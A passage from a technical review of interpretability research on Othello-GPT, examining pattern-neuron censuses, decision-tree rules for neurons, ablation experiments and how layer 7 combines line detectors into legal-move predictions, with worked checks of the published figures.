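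Lin and colleagues found few pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2, which fits with the model still updating its record of the board in those layers. *From States to Dynamics* reports that later work found most of the neurons that check for flanked discs in layers 5 and 6.

### How much of the board the detectors cover

In layers 4, 5 and 6, pattern neurons with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of all patterns. When Lin and colleagues counted all neurons with an F1 above 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%. The second count seems to have also dropped the restrictions to those layers and to neurons for a single move, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from less accurate detectors. The second count must still have excluded the permanently active neurons, since any one of them would have covered every pattern that can occur.

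The number of patterns covered depends on whether "all patterns" includes the 76 impossible ones. If it does, 75.2% of 1,036 is 779 patterns, or 81.1% of the 960 that can occur. At the looser standard, 90.6% is 939 patterns, or 97.8% of the 960, which would leave only 21 possible patterns without a detector. If the percentages already refer to the 960, they correspond to 722 and 870 patterns, which leaves 90 without a detector at the looser standard.

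Lin and colleagues' post does not make clear which reading is correct. It gives 1,036 as the number of patterns relevant to valid moves, which includes the centre squares. But it also gives a range of 15 to 18 patterns per square, which fits only the playable squares, since the centre squares have 19 each. On either reading, detectors that are each tied to one square cover most of the patterns, and the readings differ mainly in how many patterns are left to explain.

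The scores may also overstate how well some patterns are covered. Lin and colleagues reason that a neuron with a high F1 for a group must detect each pattern in the group with high recall. This holds for common patterns but can fail for rare ones. For example, a neuron might detect a short line on all 1,000 boards where it appears, miss a longer line on all 15 boards where that line appears alone, and have no false positives. Its recall would be 1,000/1,015, or 98.5%, and its F1 would be 0.993, so the longer line would count as covered even though the neuron never detects it.

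A neuron with no false alarms needs a recall of only about 98% to have an F1 of 0.99, so it can reach that score while completely missing a pattern that makes up less than 2% of the group's cases. Long lines are the most likely to be missed, because they need more squares in a particular state and because a neuron that covers a whole direction has the least margin for them. Reporting recall separately for each pattern would show whether this happens.

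The network may still detect patterns that have no detector neuron of their own, because several neurons might detect a pattern together even if none does so reliably alone. Zhang argues that many neurons mix unrelated signals, which limits how much any description of single neurons can explain. If joint detection is common, the census would underestimate the network's coverage.

### What happens when a detector is removed

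These neurons appear to contribute to the prediction as well as track a pattern accurately. Attribution shows that their outputs strongly and directly affect the logit for the matching move, and removing the neurons changes that move's probability.

For the second test, Lin and colleagues collected games containing at least one of a neuron's patterns and ablated the neuron. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the patterns make legal fell by 1.5% on average, while the probability of all other squares changed by an average of 0.03%. They conclude that the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 5 mostly promote legal moves, but do not say why they leave out layer 6. In layer 7, ablating pattern neurons raised the probability of the move that their patterns make legal.

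The contrast between −1.5% and 0.03% does not show that each neuron affects only one square, because the second figure follows from the first. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if the target loses 1.5 percentage points, the other 59 squares must gain 1.5 points between them. That is an average of 0.025 points each, which rounds to the reported 0.03. The average would be the same if the ablation greatly changed the probabilities of several other squares, as long as the gains and losses left the same total.

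The 0.03% averages away changes at particular squares, so it cannot show shared signals. The −1.5% is more informative because the arithmetic does not force the target's probability to fall.

The effect is still small. In a position with seven legal moves, the network gives each a probability of about 14.3%. Lowering the target move's probability by 1.5 percentage points, to 12.8%, takes a drop of only 0.13 in its logit. Typical legal and illegal moves differ by about 9 logits, so removing one average pattern neuron would still leave the move looking clearly legal.

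One likely reason is redundancy, since if several neurons detect the same line, the others still support the move when one is missing. Training with dropout encourages such duplication, and the census contains about twice as many pattern neurons as there are combinations of square and direction. Later layers may also compensate. If layer 7 lowers move scores that are too high, it may lower a score less when an earlier layer has already reduced it.

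The effect can also look small because more than one line can make the same move legal. If both a row and a diagonal make C0 legal, the network should still predict C0 after losing its diagonal detector, because the row is enough. An average that includes such boards mixes cases where the detector is needed with cases where it is not. Measuring the effect separately on boards where only one line makes the move legal would avoid this. The average would be diluted further if it included positions from the selected games where none of the neuron's patterns was on the board.

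Many of these neurons may also matter little. A neuron might respond to a line that other parts of the network have already accounted for, and add only a small correction. High F1 scores cannot rule this out, because they depend on when a neuron is active, not on how much it adds to the residual stream. A small average effect cannot rule it out either, because it could come from a few important neurons and many that do almost nothing.

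Removing all the detectors for a line together gives a better measure of redundancy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which extracts a rule for each neuron, reports that ablating every neuron matched to one line lowered the move's probability by an average of 5.7 points on boards with that line and 3.1 points on boards where a different line made the same move legal. The larger combined effect supports redundancy, although the two studies chose their neurons and boards differently. The 3.1-point drop suggests that some of the removed neurons also support the move through other lines. The paper takes the incomplete effect as a sign that the network can also predict these moves in other ways.

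## Turning neurons into logical rules with decision trees

The 2024 census looked for neurons that matched a preset list of line patterns, so it could find detectors only for those patterns. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Aditya Singh and colleagues instead recorded each neuron's activation in thousands of positions and used an algorithm to search for the rule that best predicted it. The search does not use any information about lines, neighbouring squares or legal moves. A resulting rule such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" would therefore be better evidence of a line detector than a match with a pattern chosen in advance.

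### Fitting a tree to one neuron

A decision tree sorts positions through a series of yes-or-no tests. The result of each test determines which test comes next, until the position reaches an end point, called a leaf. In a regression tree, each leaf stores the neuron's average activation over the training positions that ended there. That average is the prediction for any new position that reaches the leaf.

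Singh and colleagues described each position with 320 yes-or-no features: 192 for the board (mine, theirs or empty for each of 64 squares), 64 for the square of the latest move, and 64 for the squares that move flipped. These features come from the true board. Trees that used linear probe readings instead fitted about as well, so the rules also work on the network's own record of the board.

The decision trees were trained on 6,000 games, or roughly 350,000 positions. Each leaf had to contain at least 50 training examples, which excludes only very rare combinations of squares. More data would hardly have helped, since in a trial with deeper trees, the number of well-fitted neurons rose only slightly between 6,000 and 30,000 games.

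The depth limit was more restrictive. A position could pass through at most four tests, so a tree had at most 16 leaves. A line pattern with $k$ "theirs" discs has $k+2$ conditions, counting the empty square and the closing "mine" disc, so four tests can cover at most two "theirs" discs. Of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal, 532 are short enough, and the other 428 need at least five conditions. A tree can only approximate those longer patterns, for instance by leaving one disc unchecked. The tree may still fit a neuron well, because long lines appear less often than short ones.

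### From a tree to a rule

Suppose a neuron responds to the two shortest lines on the example diagonal. A tree for it could have these six leaves, with invented activations:

| C0 | D1 | E2 | F3 | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not empty | any | any | any | 0.0 |
| empty | not theirs | any | any | 0.0 |
| empty | theirs | empty | any | 0.0 |
| empty | theirs | mine | any | 2.1 |
| empty | theirs | theirs | not mine | 0.1 |
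| empty | theirs | theirs | mine | 1.8 |

To turn the tree into a logical rule, Singh and colleagues first sorted its leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's threshold. This method places the cut where the values within each group vary least:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \big[\,n_{\text{on}}(t)\,\sigma^2_{\text{on}}(t) + n_{\text{off}}(t)\,\sigma^2_{\text{off}}(t)\,\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of values in a group and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. In the example, the cut falls between 0.1 and 1.8, which leaves two "on" leaves. The tests on the way to an "on" leaf must all come out as required, so each path is an AND. The neuron is on if a position reaches either leaf, so an OR joins the paths:

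$$(\text{C0 empty} \wedge \text{D1 theirs} \wedge \text{E2 mine}) \vee (\text{C0 empty} \wedge \text{D1 theirs} \wedge \text{E2 theirs} \wedge \text{F3 mine}).$$

Logicians call this form, an OR of ANDs, disjunctive normal form. The raw paths often use more tests than necessary. For example, a tree might establish that E2 is "mine" by ruling out "theirs" and then "empty". Singh and colleagues simplified such pairs of tests to "E2 is mine".

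Otsu's threshold always splits the leaves into two groups, even when there is no natural gap between their values. If the leaf values were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the neuron would have a graded response, but the method would still assign it an on-off rule. A high R-squared does not rule out a graded response, since a tree can predict a different strength at every leaf. The logical rule simplifies the tree, which already approximates the neuron.

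Singh and colleagues released a Python tool that uses the rules to look up neurons by function. Given the query "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", the tool returns every neuron whose rule is true when those three conditions hold. The results include the example neuron, because the query satisfies the shorter of its two clauses. They exclude a neuron that detects only the row from C0 through C1 to C2, because the query doesn't specify the states of C1 and C2.

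A neuron can match the query without being specific to the pattern. For example, a neuron whose whole rule was "C0 is empty" would match, although it would be active on many boards without the diagonal. An experiment that removes all matching neurons could therefore remove some with a broader role.

### How well the trees fit

In layer 5, the trees had an R-squared above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons that simple rules described well, which fits the idea that these layers work out legal moves from the finished board record.

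Not all of the 913 neurons are pattern neurons. The features include the latest move and the latest flips, so a neuron that only detected a flip on G2 could score high. An R-squared of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained.

This count and the census measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other. A neuron might pass its threshold exactly when a line is present, giving it an F1 near 1 and qualifying it as a pattern neuron, but still have a low R-squared because its activation varies for reasons the tree cannot capture. A tree could also predict a neuron's activation quite well even if the neuron has nothing to do with playable lines.

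Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two other methods that used the same features. Lasso regression predicts the activation $a$ as a weighted sum of the features $f_i$ and penalizes large weights, so that most of them become zero:

$$\hat a = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i f_i, \qquad \text{minimizing } \sum (a-\hat a)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

The trees had consistently higher R-squared scores than lasso. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons have sharp decision boundaries, which a few combined conditions approximate well. But lasso models a neuron as a weighted sum and leaves out the GELU applied to that sum, so it would fit poorly even if the neuron only added up the states of three squares before the GELU. A weighted sum followed by GELU would be a fairer comparison, and it might describe some neurons better than a tree with four tests.

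Singh and colleagues also compared the trees with RIPPER, an established algorithm that learns compact rules for yes-or-no classification. For this comparison, they counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum in the training data, and trained the trees to predict whether it was on. The trees had higher F1 scores than RIPPER. Because RIPPER also produces sets of AND rules, this result shows that the trees were better at finding such rules, but it is only limited evidence about the neurons themselves.

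### Checking the rules against the weights

A decision tree selects squares that predict a neuron's activation, but the neuron may not take input from those squares. The states of nearby squares are correlated because discs spread outwards from the centre and every move must flip a neighbouring disc. A tree could therefore test a square that usually changes along with the one the neuron responds to. The neuron's input weights provide a separate check because they determine which directions in the residual stream affect it.

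Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with five kinds of probe direction, for "mine", "theirs", "empty", "flipped" and "just played". They kept the features whose cosine similarity with the weights was more than two standard deviations from the mean. If $P$ is this set and $M$ is the set of features that a method such as the tree ranks highest, then

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}.$$

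Suppose the weights pick out "C0 empty", "D1 theirs", "E2 mine" and "F3 mine", while the tree uses the first three and "G6 theirs". Three of the four features in $P$ also appear in $M$, so containment is 0.75. The two sets share three of their five distinct features, so the Jaccard index is 0.6. The Jaccard index is lower because it also counts the mistaken G6 feature, which containment leaves out.

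The trees scored higher than lasso and RIPPER on both measures. This makes it less likely that the trees fit better mainly because they use squares that happen to be correlated with the real inputs. The comparison assumes that the probe directions capture the inputs the neurons use. Singh and colleagues found no second linear board encoding after layer 5, which supports that assumption. Still, the comparison misses any input outside the probe directions, such as the unexplained part of L5N1393's weights.

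### Replacing neurons with their trees

A rule can predict a neuron's activation and still miss the part that matters for the network's output. To test for this, Singh and colleagues replaced neuron activations in Othello-GPT with the trees' predictions, but only for neurons whose trees had an R-squared above 0.7. They started with the earliest layer and gradually added more, then repeated the experiment starting from the later layers. They left out layer 7, which seems to make final adjustments to the output and which simple rules describe poorly.

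They measured the accuracy of the legal-move predictions and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs before and after the change. If the original network gives move $m$ the probability $p(m)$ and the altered network gives it $q(m)$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_m p(m)\,\log\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}.$$

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it can be above zero even when every legal move is still more probable than every illegal one.

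Accuracy remained high and the divergence stayed low when the trees' predictions replaced the neurons' activations. When Singh and colleagues instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activations, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The network therefore depends on these neurons, and the tree predictions must preserve much of what they contribute.

This does not mean that the trees could replace the whole network, because more than half the neurons in layer 5 had an R-squared of 0.7 or less and continued to work as before. These neurons may supply information that the trees lack or correct some of the trees' errors.

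The trees also use the true board as input, while the neurons depend on the network's own record of it. If that record contains an error, a tree can still give the right answer. The experiment therefore tests whether the rules describe what neurons do with a known board, but it does not test how the network works out the board.

### Removing the detectors for one line

Singh and colleagues' most specific test concerns single lines. If a group of neurons detects one diagonal through a square, removing those neurons should lower the square's score much more when that diagonal makes the square legal than when a row or column does.

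They ran this test for each of the 60 playable squares, using two short patterns per square. Each pattern had an empty square, one "theirs" disc and one "mine" disc. One pattern was a diagonal pointing towards the middle of the board, and the other was part of a row or column. They matched the two patterns for distance from the four centre squares and randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control.

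Singh and colleagues then used the query tool to find the neurons whose rules matched the target. From 500 test games, they collected one group of positions with only the target pattern and another with only the control. They set the matching neurons to zero in both groups.

In the running example, the target might be the diagonal from C0 through D1 to E2, and the control might be the row from C0 through C1 to C2. The test would remove the same neurons on both kinds of board and measure the score for C0. That score should fall mainly on boards with the diagonal if the neurons detect the diagonal, but on both kinds if removing them harms the model's performance in general.

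The table gives average results, with the target-to-control ratio calculated from the published figures. The last three rows show how often the square's probability fell below 1%, 5% or 10% of its original value. Accuracy here is the share of positions in which the top $K$ moves are all legal, where $K$ is the number of legal moves.

| Measure | 60 squares: target | Control | Ratio | 48 outer squares: target | Control | Ratio |
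|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Drop in accuracy | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 2.0 | 0.0016 | 0.00065 | 2.5 |
| Below 1% of original | 0.058 | 0.015 | 3.9 | 0.077 | 0.0076 | 10.1 |
| Below 5% of original | 0.191 | 0.062 | 3.1 | 0.239 | 0.040 | 6.0 |
| Below 10% of original | 0.287 | 0.094 | 3.1 | 0.344 | 0.079 | 4.4 |

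Removing the neurons did more damage on target boards than on control boards on every measure. This is good evidence that the rules identify neurons with some preference for the correct line, because both groups of boards tested the same square with the same neurons removed.

The preference looks stronger on some measures than on others. Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that the damage is about 5 to 10 times stronger for the target patterns. Of the twelve comparisons in the table, only the two that use the 1% and 5% thresholds for the 48 outer squares are in or near that range. Across all 60 squares, the ratios are between 3 and 4 for the threshold measures and about 2 for the average changes in logit and probability.

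The threshold measures count only large effects. In a position with seven equally likely legal moves, a move's logit must fall by about 4.8, with the other logits unchanged, for its probability to drop below 1% of its starting value. The average fall on target boards was 1.6. Even among the outer squares, the ablation nearly eliminated the move in 7.7% of target cases. The 10-fold ratio therefore compares how often the ablation nearly eliminates a move, not how large its typical effect is.

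### Why accuracy barely changes

Removing the target neurons across all 60 squares lowered accuracy only from 99.996% to 99.4%, but accuracy can understate how much the neurons matter. Othello-GPT gives all legal moves roughly equal probabilities and illegal moves far lower ones, so a legal move can lose most of its probability before an illegal one overtakes it. Until that happens, the position still counts as correct.

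Singh and colleagues illustrate this with ablations that lowered the logit of D1. In one case, it fell from 8.56 to 4.05, while illegal moves were at about 2.19. If the logits of the other legal moves stay the same, this drop of 4.51 divides D1's odds against them by $e^{4.51}$, or about 91, but the prediction still counted as accurate. It also counted as accurate in a second case, where D1 fell to 2.60, barely above illegal moves at 2.26. The measure registered an error only in a third case, where D1 fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves.

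In the table, the target logit fell further for the 48 outer squares than for all 60, but accuracy fell less. This is another sign that accuracy is a poor measure of the size of the effect. Accuracy is similarly insensitive in the experiment where Singh and colleagues replaced neurons with trees, so the low KL divergence there is better evidence than the high accuracy.

### Weaker results near the centre

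Singh and colleagues analysed 48 squares separately after finding weak results for the other 12, which surround the four centre squares. They suggest that the network uses more shared processing for these inner squares. Because they chose the 48 squares after seeing the results for all squares, the higher ratios come from squares where they already knew the method worked better.

The table allows a rough estimate for the inner squares. If each column is a plain average over squares, the average logit drop on the 12 inner squares must be

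$$\frac{60 \times 1.612 - 48 \times 1.854}{12} \approx 0.64$$

for the target and, by the same calculation, 0.89 for the control. On this estimate, removing the neurons did slightly more damage when the wrong line was present. The figures cannot be exact, because the same calculation for the 1% threshold gives a negative share of cases. The averages may weight squares unequally, or the random choice of targets may have differed between the two analyses. Even so, they give little support for line-specific detectors around the centre.

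Shared processing could mean that one neuron supports several lines through the same square, or that it supports several squares. The reported results cover only the effect on the chosen square, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities. Measuring the changes at neighbouring squares would help, since a compact algorithm would reuse the same signals there.

The damage on control boards may also have more ordinary causes. The lookup can return neurons with broad rules, such as "C0 is empty", which would matter whichever line was present. Some control boards may also contain a longer line along the target's diagonal. In the running example, a board with the row C1 to C2 could also have "theirs" discs on D1 and E2 and a "mine" disc on F3. A neuron that responds to diagonal lines of several lengths would then be active, and removing it would lower C0's score even though the short target pattern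 is absent.

As in the 2024 ablations, other lines could also reduce the effect on target boards, because the selection excluded only the chosen control pattern.

### What the trees leave out

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that four tests are too few for some neurons, including those that depend on five conditions at once or respond to continuous quantities. Deeper trees would capture longer lines but would be harder to read, since each extra level can double the number of paths.

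Zhang's work on the smaller 6 by 6 network helps show whether deeper trees would be enough. Zhang fitted trees to the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward blocks, rather than to the network's original neurons. The trees could be up to ten tests deep and use about 700 features of the game. Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. A single tree achieved an F1 above 0.9 for about 71% of the transcoder features. Another 13.3% needed the forest, and neither method was good enough for 13.1%.

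Zhang concludes that missing input features are a bigger obstacle than the limited power of a single tree, but for the transcoders the two problems are about equally common. The conclusion fits sparse autoencoders better. These apply a similar decomposition to the residual stream, and 7.7% of their features needed the forest, while neither method worked for 20.0%. Both results come from trees much deeper than Singh and colleagues', so they do not show that a depth of four is sufficient.

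Another limitation is that the analysis uses single neurons as its units. Zhang attributes the imperfect fit of the neuron trees (an R-squared of about 0.8) to the mixing of unrelated signals in one neuron, and notes that some sparse features have an F1 above 0.99. But R-squared and F1 are not comparable, so the gap between the two numbers does not measure how much mixing matters. In the last layer of Zhang's network, only 1.8% of the transcoder features had an F1 above 0.99, so separating mixed signals does not by itself make late-layer computations simple.

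Trees for single neurons also don't capture what attention heads do between moves, such as the colour copying described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. Singh and colleagues suggest extending the trees to groups of neurons and to features that span several moves. Extending them to groups may be the most useful for legality, because a square's final score adds up the outputs of many neurons, including those that no short rule describes well.

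## How many detectors become one prediction

Pattern neurons, neurons with broader rules and attention heads all write to the same residual stream, and a move's logit is the sum of their contributions. Othello's rules are not additive, though, because one playable line makes a move legal and a second should change nothing.

### Reading the scores layer by layer

The logit lens is a way to follow this sum as it builds up. It takes the network's final matrix, which normally turns the stream into logits after layer 7, and applies it to the stream after an earlier layer. If $x_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $u_m$ is the final matrix's vector for move $m$, the lens score is

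$$s_\ell(m) = u_m \cdot x_\ell.$$

The change in the score for $m$ from one layer to the next is the combined contribution of the later layer's heads and neurons, ignoring a rescaling of the stream just before the matrix.

Lin and colleagues' *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the post with the census of pattern neurons, plots these scores for a typical position. Scores for legal moves rise gradually through the layers while scores for illegal moves fall, and the post reports the same trend in other games and at other stages of play. Most of the gap between them opens in the last two layers, after the board record has largely settled. The two steps have no sharp boundary, though, and even very early layers give some indication of which moves are legal.

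Some early separation is expected because the network can rule out occupied squares before it has computed who owns any disc. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the attention heads of layer 0.

A gradual rise fits the idea that many detectors in several layers each add a little. It would also fit a compact algorithm that checks a line one disc at a time, which would also need several layers. If the network extends each line step by step, moves with short lines should rise before moves with long ones, whereas separate detectors could recognize both in the same layer. *From States to Dynamics* points out that the 2024 analysis treated legal moves as a single class, so it cannot show whether line length matters.

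The lens also detects information only once it points towards a logit. The stream can hold everything needed to work out that C0 is legal while C0's lens score is still low. A low score in an early layer is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks the information, though a correct set of top moves is good evidence that the information is present. Nanda and colleagues used the lens to identify the layer where legal moves appeared in the late-game positions in which they found those moves before a complete board. This limitation could only have made the moves appear later than they really did.

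### Empty squares next to discs

Lin and colleagues noticed that, among illegal moves, empty squares next to an occupied square tend to have higher logits than the rest. They suspect that the network has learned the simple rule that a move needs an occupied neighbour. Every legal move meets this condition, but so do many illegal ones. For example, if D1 is "mine" and the other squares around C0 are empty, C0 has an occupied neighbour but no disc to flip.

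Partial matches are another possible cause. A line detector with a soft threshold might respond weakly when C0 is empty and D1 is "theirs", even if no "mine" disc closes the line. Such responses would also favour squares next to discs, but only "theirs" discs, because no line pattern has a "mine" disc next to the empty square, whereas a rule about occupied neighbours would treat both colours alike.

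Separating the illegal squares by type would help decide between these explanations. *From States to Dynamics* sorts empty squares into suitable types: those away from all discs, those that touch only the mover's own discs, those next to an opposing disc with no closed line, and those where only the opponent could move. It uses these types to study rule violations but does not follow the squares' scores through the layers. If partial matches are responsible, squares next to an opposing disc should score higher than squares that touch only the mover's own discs.

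### Why adding detectors overshoots

Suppose C0 is empty and two lines make it legal, the diagonal (D1 theirs, E2 mine) and the row (C1 theirs, C2 mine). The detectors for both lines raise C0's logit. If only one line makes a move legal, only that line's detectors raise its logit. But the two moves are equally likely in the training games, so the model should give them the same probability.

The cost of a second boost is easy to calculate. Take a position with eight legal moves at equal logits and illegal moves so low that they can be ignored. Each legal move has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. If one move gets $b$ extra logit points, its probability becomes

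$$p = \frac{e^b}{e^b + 7}.$$

| Extra logit points | Boosted move | Each other legal move | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 11.6% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 28.0% | 10.3% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.337 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 5.796 |

Adding one point to the move's score more than doubles its probability, to about 28%. The top-scoring move is still legal in every row, but the loss rises, so training discourages such an imbalance.

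The last row matters because typical legal and illegal moves differ by about nine logits. If the detectors for each line added all nine, a move with two lines would get nearly all the probability. The network's actual predictions are far more even. In this example, legal moves get between 11% and 14% each, so the network has to keep each one's logit within about 0.14 of the others while still raising them all far above the illegal moves.

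GELU does not provide this limit by itself, because a stronger input keeps producing a stronger output. But a later neuron can subtract the excess. Let $z$ be the height that earlier layers have given C0 above the illegal moves, and let $c$ be the height it should have. A neuron that receives $z - c$ as its input and lowers C0's logit by its own activation leaves approximately

$$z - \max(0,\, z - c) = \min(z,\, c).$$

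With $c = 9$, a move with one nine-point boost stays at 9, and a move with two such boosts drops from 18 to 9. Adding and capping together implement the rules' "at least one line" condition. One correcting neuron per square would be enough, whichever lines were present.

### Neurons that lower the scores of legal moves

In layer 7, Lin and colleagues found pattern neurons that detect lines for a single square, as in earlier layers, but lower the probability of the legal move there instead of raising it. Ablating one raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, whereas ablations in layers 3 to 6 lowered it by 1.5%. Nearly all of the layer 7 neurons also have output weights that strongly reduce the logit of the matching move, with attribution values below −0.8.

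If the 15% is in percentage points, as the figures for the earlier layers appear to be, an average ablation would raise the probability of a move in the example from 12.5% to 27.5%. That is about one logit point, roughly seven times the change in layers 3 to 6. Some of this difference may arise because no later layer can compensate for a neuron ablated in layer 7.

Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons exist because training on random moves rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. On this hypothesis, earlier detectors overshoot and layer 7 pulls the moves back towards a common level. The idea fits their wider impression, which they call anecdotal, that rules in the attention heads and feed-forward blocks often cancel one another out. They add that some of this cancelling happens in parallel, so one rule isn't always correcting another.

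The layer-7 neurons could produce the same ablation result without evening out the legal moves. Suppose they lowered every legal move's logit by one point, no matter how many lines supported the move. Removing the neuron for one move would still raise that move from 12.5% to 28%. But softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the neurons together would leave the legal moves as uneven as before and only narrow the gap between legal and illegal moves.

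Lin and colleagues counted a neuron as a pattern neuron only if it was active almost every time one of its patterns appeared, including on boards where only one line makes the move legal. A neuron that responded only to the excess from a second line would have missed too many of these boards to qualify. The neurons they ablated therefore also lower the prediction for moves with a single line. This lowering could still be a correction if duplicate detectors raise the prediction too much even for single-line moves, or if the neurons respond more strongly when the excess is greater. The F1 score would not reflect the second effect.

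Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing moves that have one playable line with moves that have several. Moves with several lines should have higher lens scores after layer 6, and layer 7 should remove most of the difference. Researchers could also ablate all the layer-7 pattern neurons together. If these neurons equalize the moves, ablating them should raise the probability of moves with several lines the most. If they instead lower every legal move's score by the same amount, ablating them should hardly change the proportions among legal moves. A third test would be to train a network on games that favour some legal moves in a known way. Its last layer should then shift its predictions towards those unequal frequencies.

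Results from a smaller network also suggest that the last layer works differently from earlier ones. In Zhang's six-layer model for the 6 by 6 board, the sparse substitute for the last feed-forward block used about 228 features at a time, compared with about 30 in the layer before. To preserve the model's accuracy, Zhang had to keep at least 800 features in the last layer, compared with 265 in the layer before. Many small adjustments to the moves' scores could produce this pattern, but Zhang did not test whether the features lower the scores of legal moves.

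Zhang's linear probe for the board also became less accurate in the last layer, falling from 98.0% to 96.8%, which Zhang reads as a sign that the layer is specializing in output. *From States to Dynamics* found almost no such drop in Othello-GPT, where accuracy was 99.48% after layer 6 and 99.43% after layer 7, so the last layer of this network leaves the board information nearly intact, whatever it does to the move scores.

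### Neurons that follow the move number

Some neurons respond to how far the game has progressed and hardly at all to which moves the players made. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and give neuron 18 in layer 0 as an example. They found evidence that these neurons get the move number from the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each move's place in the list.

The move number helps predict which squares are likely to be legal. Edge and corner squares are rarely playable early in the game, because discs spread outwards from the centre. According to a reply in the comments under the post, nobody can play in the top left corner within the first five moves. Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network uses clock neurons to raise or lower the scores of such squares as the game goes on. The rule may stop being useful in the last few moves, when almost every square is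 full.

A clock neuron could supply a starting estimate of the probability that a move is legal, which the line detectors then revise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corner is legal in 1% of positions at move 15 and in 20% at move 50. The log odds rise from −4.6 to −1.4, so a network using only the move number should raise its score for the corner by 3.2 between the two moves.

This estimate would be useless to a network that always recognized every line, since the board alone determines which moves are legal. Clock neurons would help only where the detectors are uncertain or incomplete, which is why Lin and colleagues see them as possible further evidence for a set of fallible rules. Other rough cues would also help only in those cases. For example, Nanda and colleagues suggest that, late in the game, the network might combine the fact that a square is empty with facts such as whether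 it is on the border or surrounded by "mine" discs.

The conjecture about corners is untested, and a signal for the move number could have other uses. For example, attention heads combine information from a list that grows with every move, so later layers might need the move number to use the result correctly. Ablating the clock neurons would help distinguish these possibilities. If the neurons suppress corner predictions early in the game, removing them should raise the corners' logits in early positions and change little elsewhere. If they help with the board record, the probes should also become less accurate.

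Zhang's model has a feature that resembles a clock but depends on more of the position. It is active when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves are legal. This rule matches the feature's activity with an F1 of 0.959. In one game, its activation grew from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32. The feature is in layer 1, so a network can have a rough endgame signal long before it finishes computing the legal moves.

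### A shortcut into the last layer

An experiment in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* shows that the network can do well without most of the direct route from pattern neurons in the middle layers to the logits. In the simplest picture of the final sum, these neurons' outputs stay in the residual stream and contribute directly to the logits, and layer 7 makes a last adjustment.

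The feed-forward block of layer 7 normally receives everything that earlier layers have written at the current move, plus the output of layer 7's own attention heads. If $w_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ added to the stream at that move, the input is

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{6} w_\ell + \text{Att}_7.$$

Maar replaced it with

$$\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}} = x_0 + \text{Att}_7.$$

This removes the direct contributions of layers 1 to 6, including anything their pattern neurons added to the logits. It keeps the residual stream from the end of layer 0 and the attention output, which the heads still compute from the intact residual streams at the end of layer 6.

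On 1,024 test games, the network's top move was illegal in 0.061% of cases with the replacement, compared with 0.007% without it. If Maar scored 59 predictions per game, these rates correspond to about 37 and 4 illegal moves. Even with the replacement, the network chose a legal move more than 99.9% of the time.

The F1 score measures the damage better because it covers the whole set of legal moves, and it fell from 0.993 to 0.961. If the network predicts as many moves as there are legal ones, F1 is the share of predicted moves that are legal. In a position with eight legal moves, an F1 of 0.961 would then mean about 0.31 illegal predictions on average, up from 0.06. The direct contributions of layers 1 to 6 therefore improve the predictions, but most of the information about legality reaches the output without them.

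Layers 1 to 6 may still help work out which moves are legal. The layer-7 heads read the streams from the end of layer 6, and a head can attend to the current move as well as to earlier ones, so anything those layers have computed at the current move can still reach the feed-forward block through attention. Maar makes an exception for this connection when he says that the layer-6 stream is mostly unnecessary.

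Maar measured an average variance of only 0.0007 in the attention patterns over 200 games. Because attention is nearly fixed, a head mostly mixes the streams in constant proportions and outputs a linear function of the mixture. The board record and the scores for legal moves are both linear in the stream, so a head could copy either.

The result therefore leaves at least two possibilities open. Layers 5 and 6 may work out which moves are legal, and the heads of layer 7 may copy the answer. Or the heads may copy the board, and the feed-forward block of layer 7 may check the lines itself. The network could also do some of both. The experiment does show that accurate prediction does not depend on the middle layers' detectors adding their outputs directly to the final logits. A logit lens applied after layer 6 measures only that direct contribution, so it can miss information about legal moves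 that attention brings in at layer 7.

The result also bears on the layer-7 neurons that lower legal moves. If they subtracted a fixed amount whenever a line was present, removing the boosts from earlier layers might have pushed many legal moves too low. The high accuracy suggests either that attention also provides much of the boost, or that the neurons subtract less when there is less to correct. Recording their activations during Maar's replacement would show which.

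Maar also tried replacing later layers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with their averages at early moves, and early layers, such as 1 and 2, with theirs at late moves, but neither kept performance close to normal. The layers are still needed to produce the input to the layer-7 heads, even if their direct contributions to the final stream are mostly dispensable.

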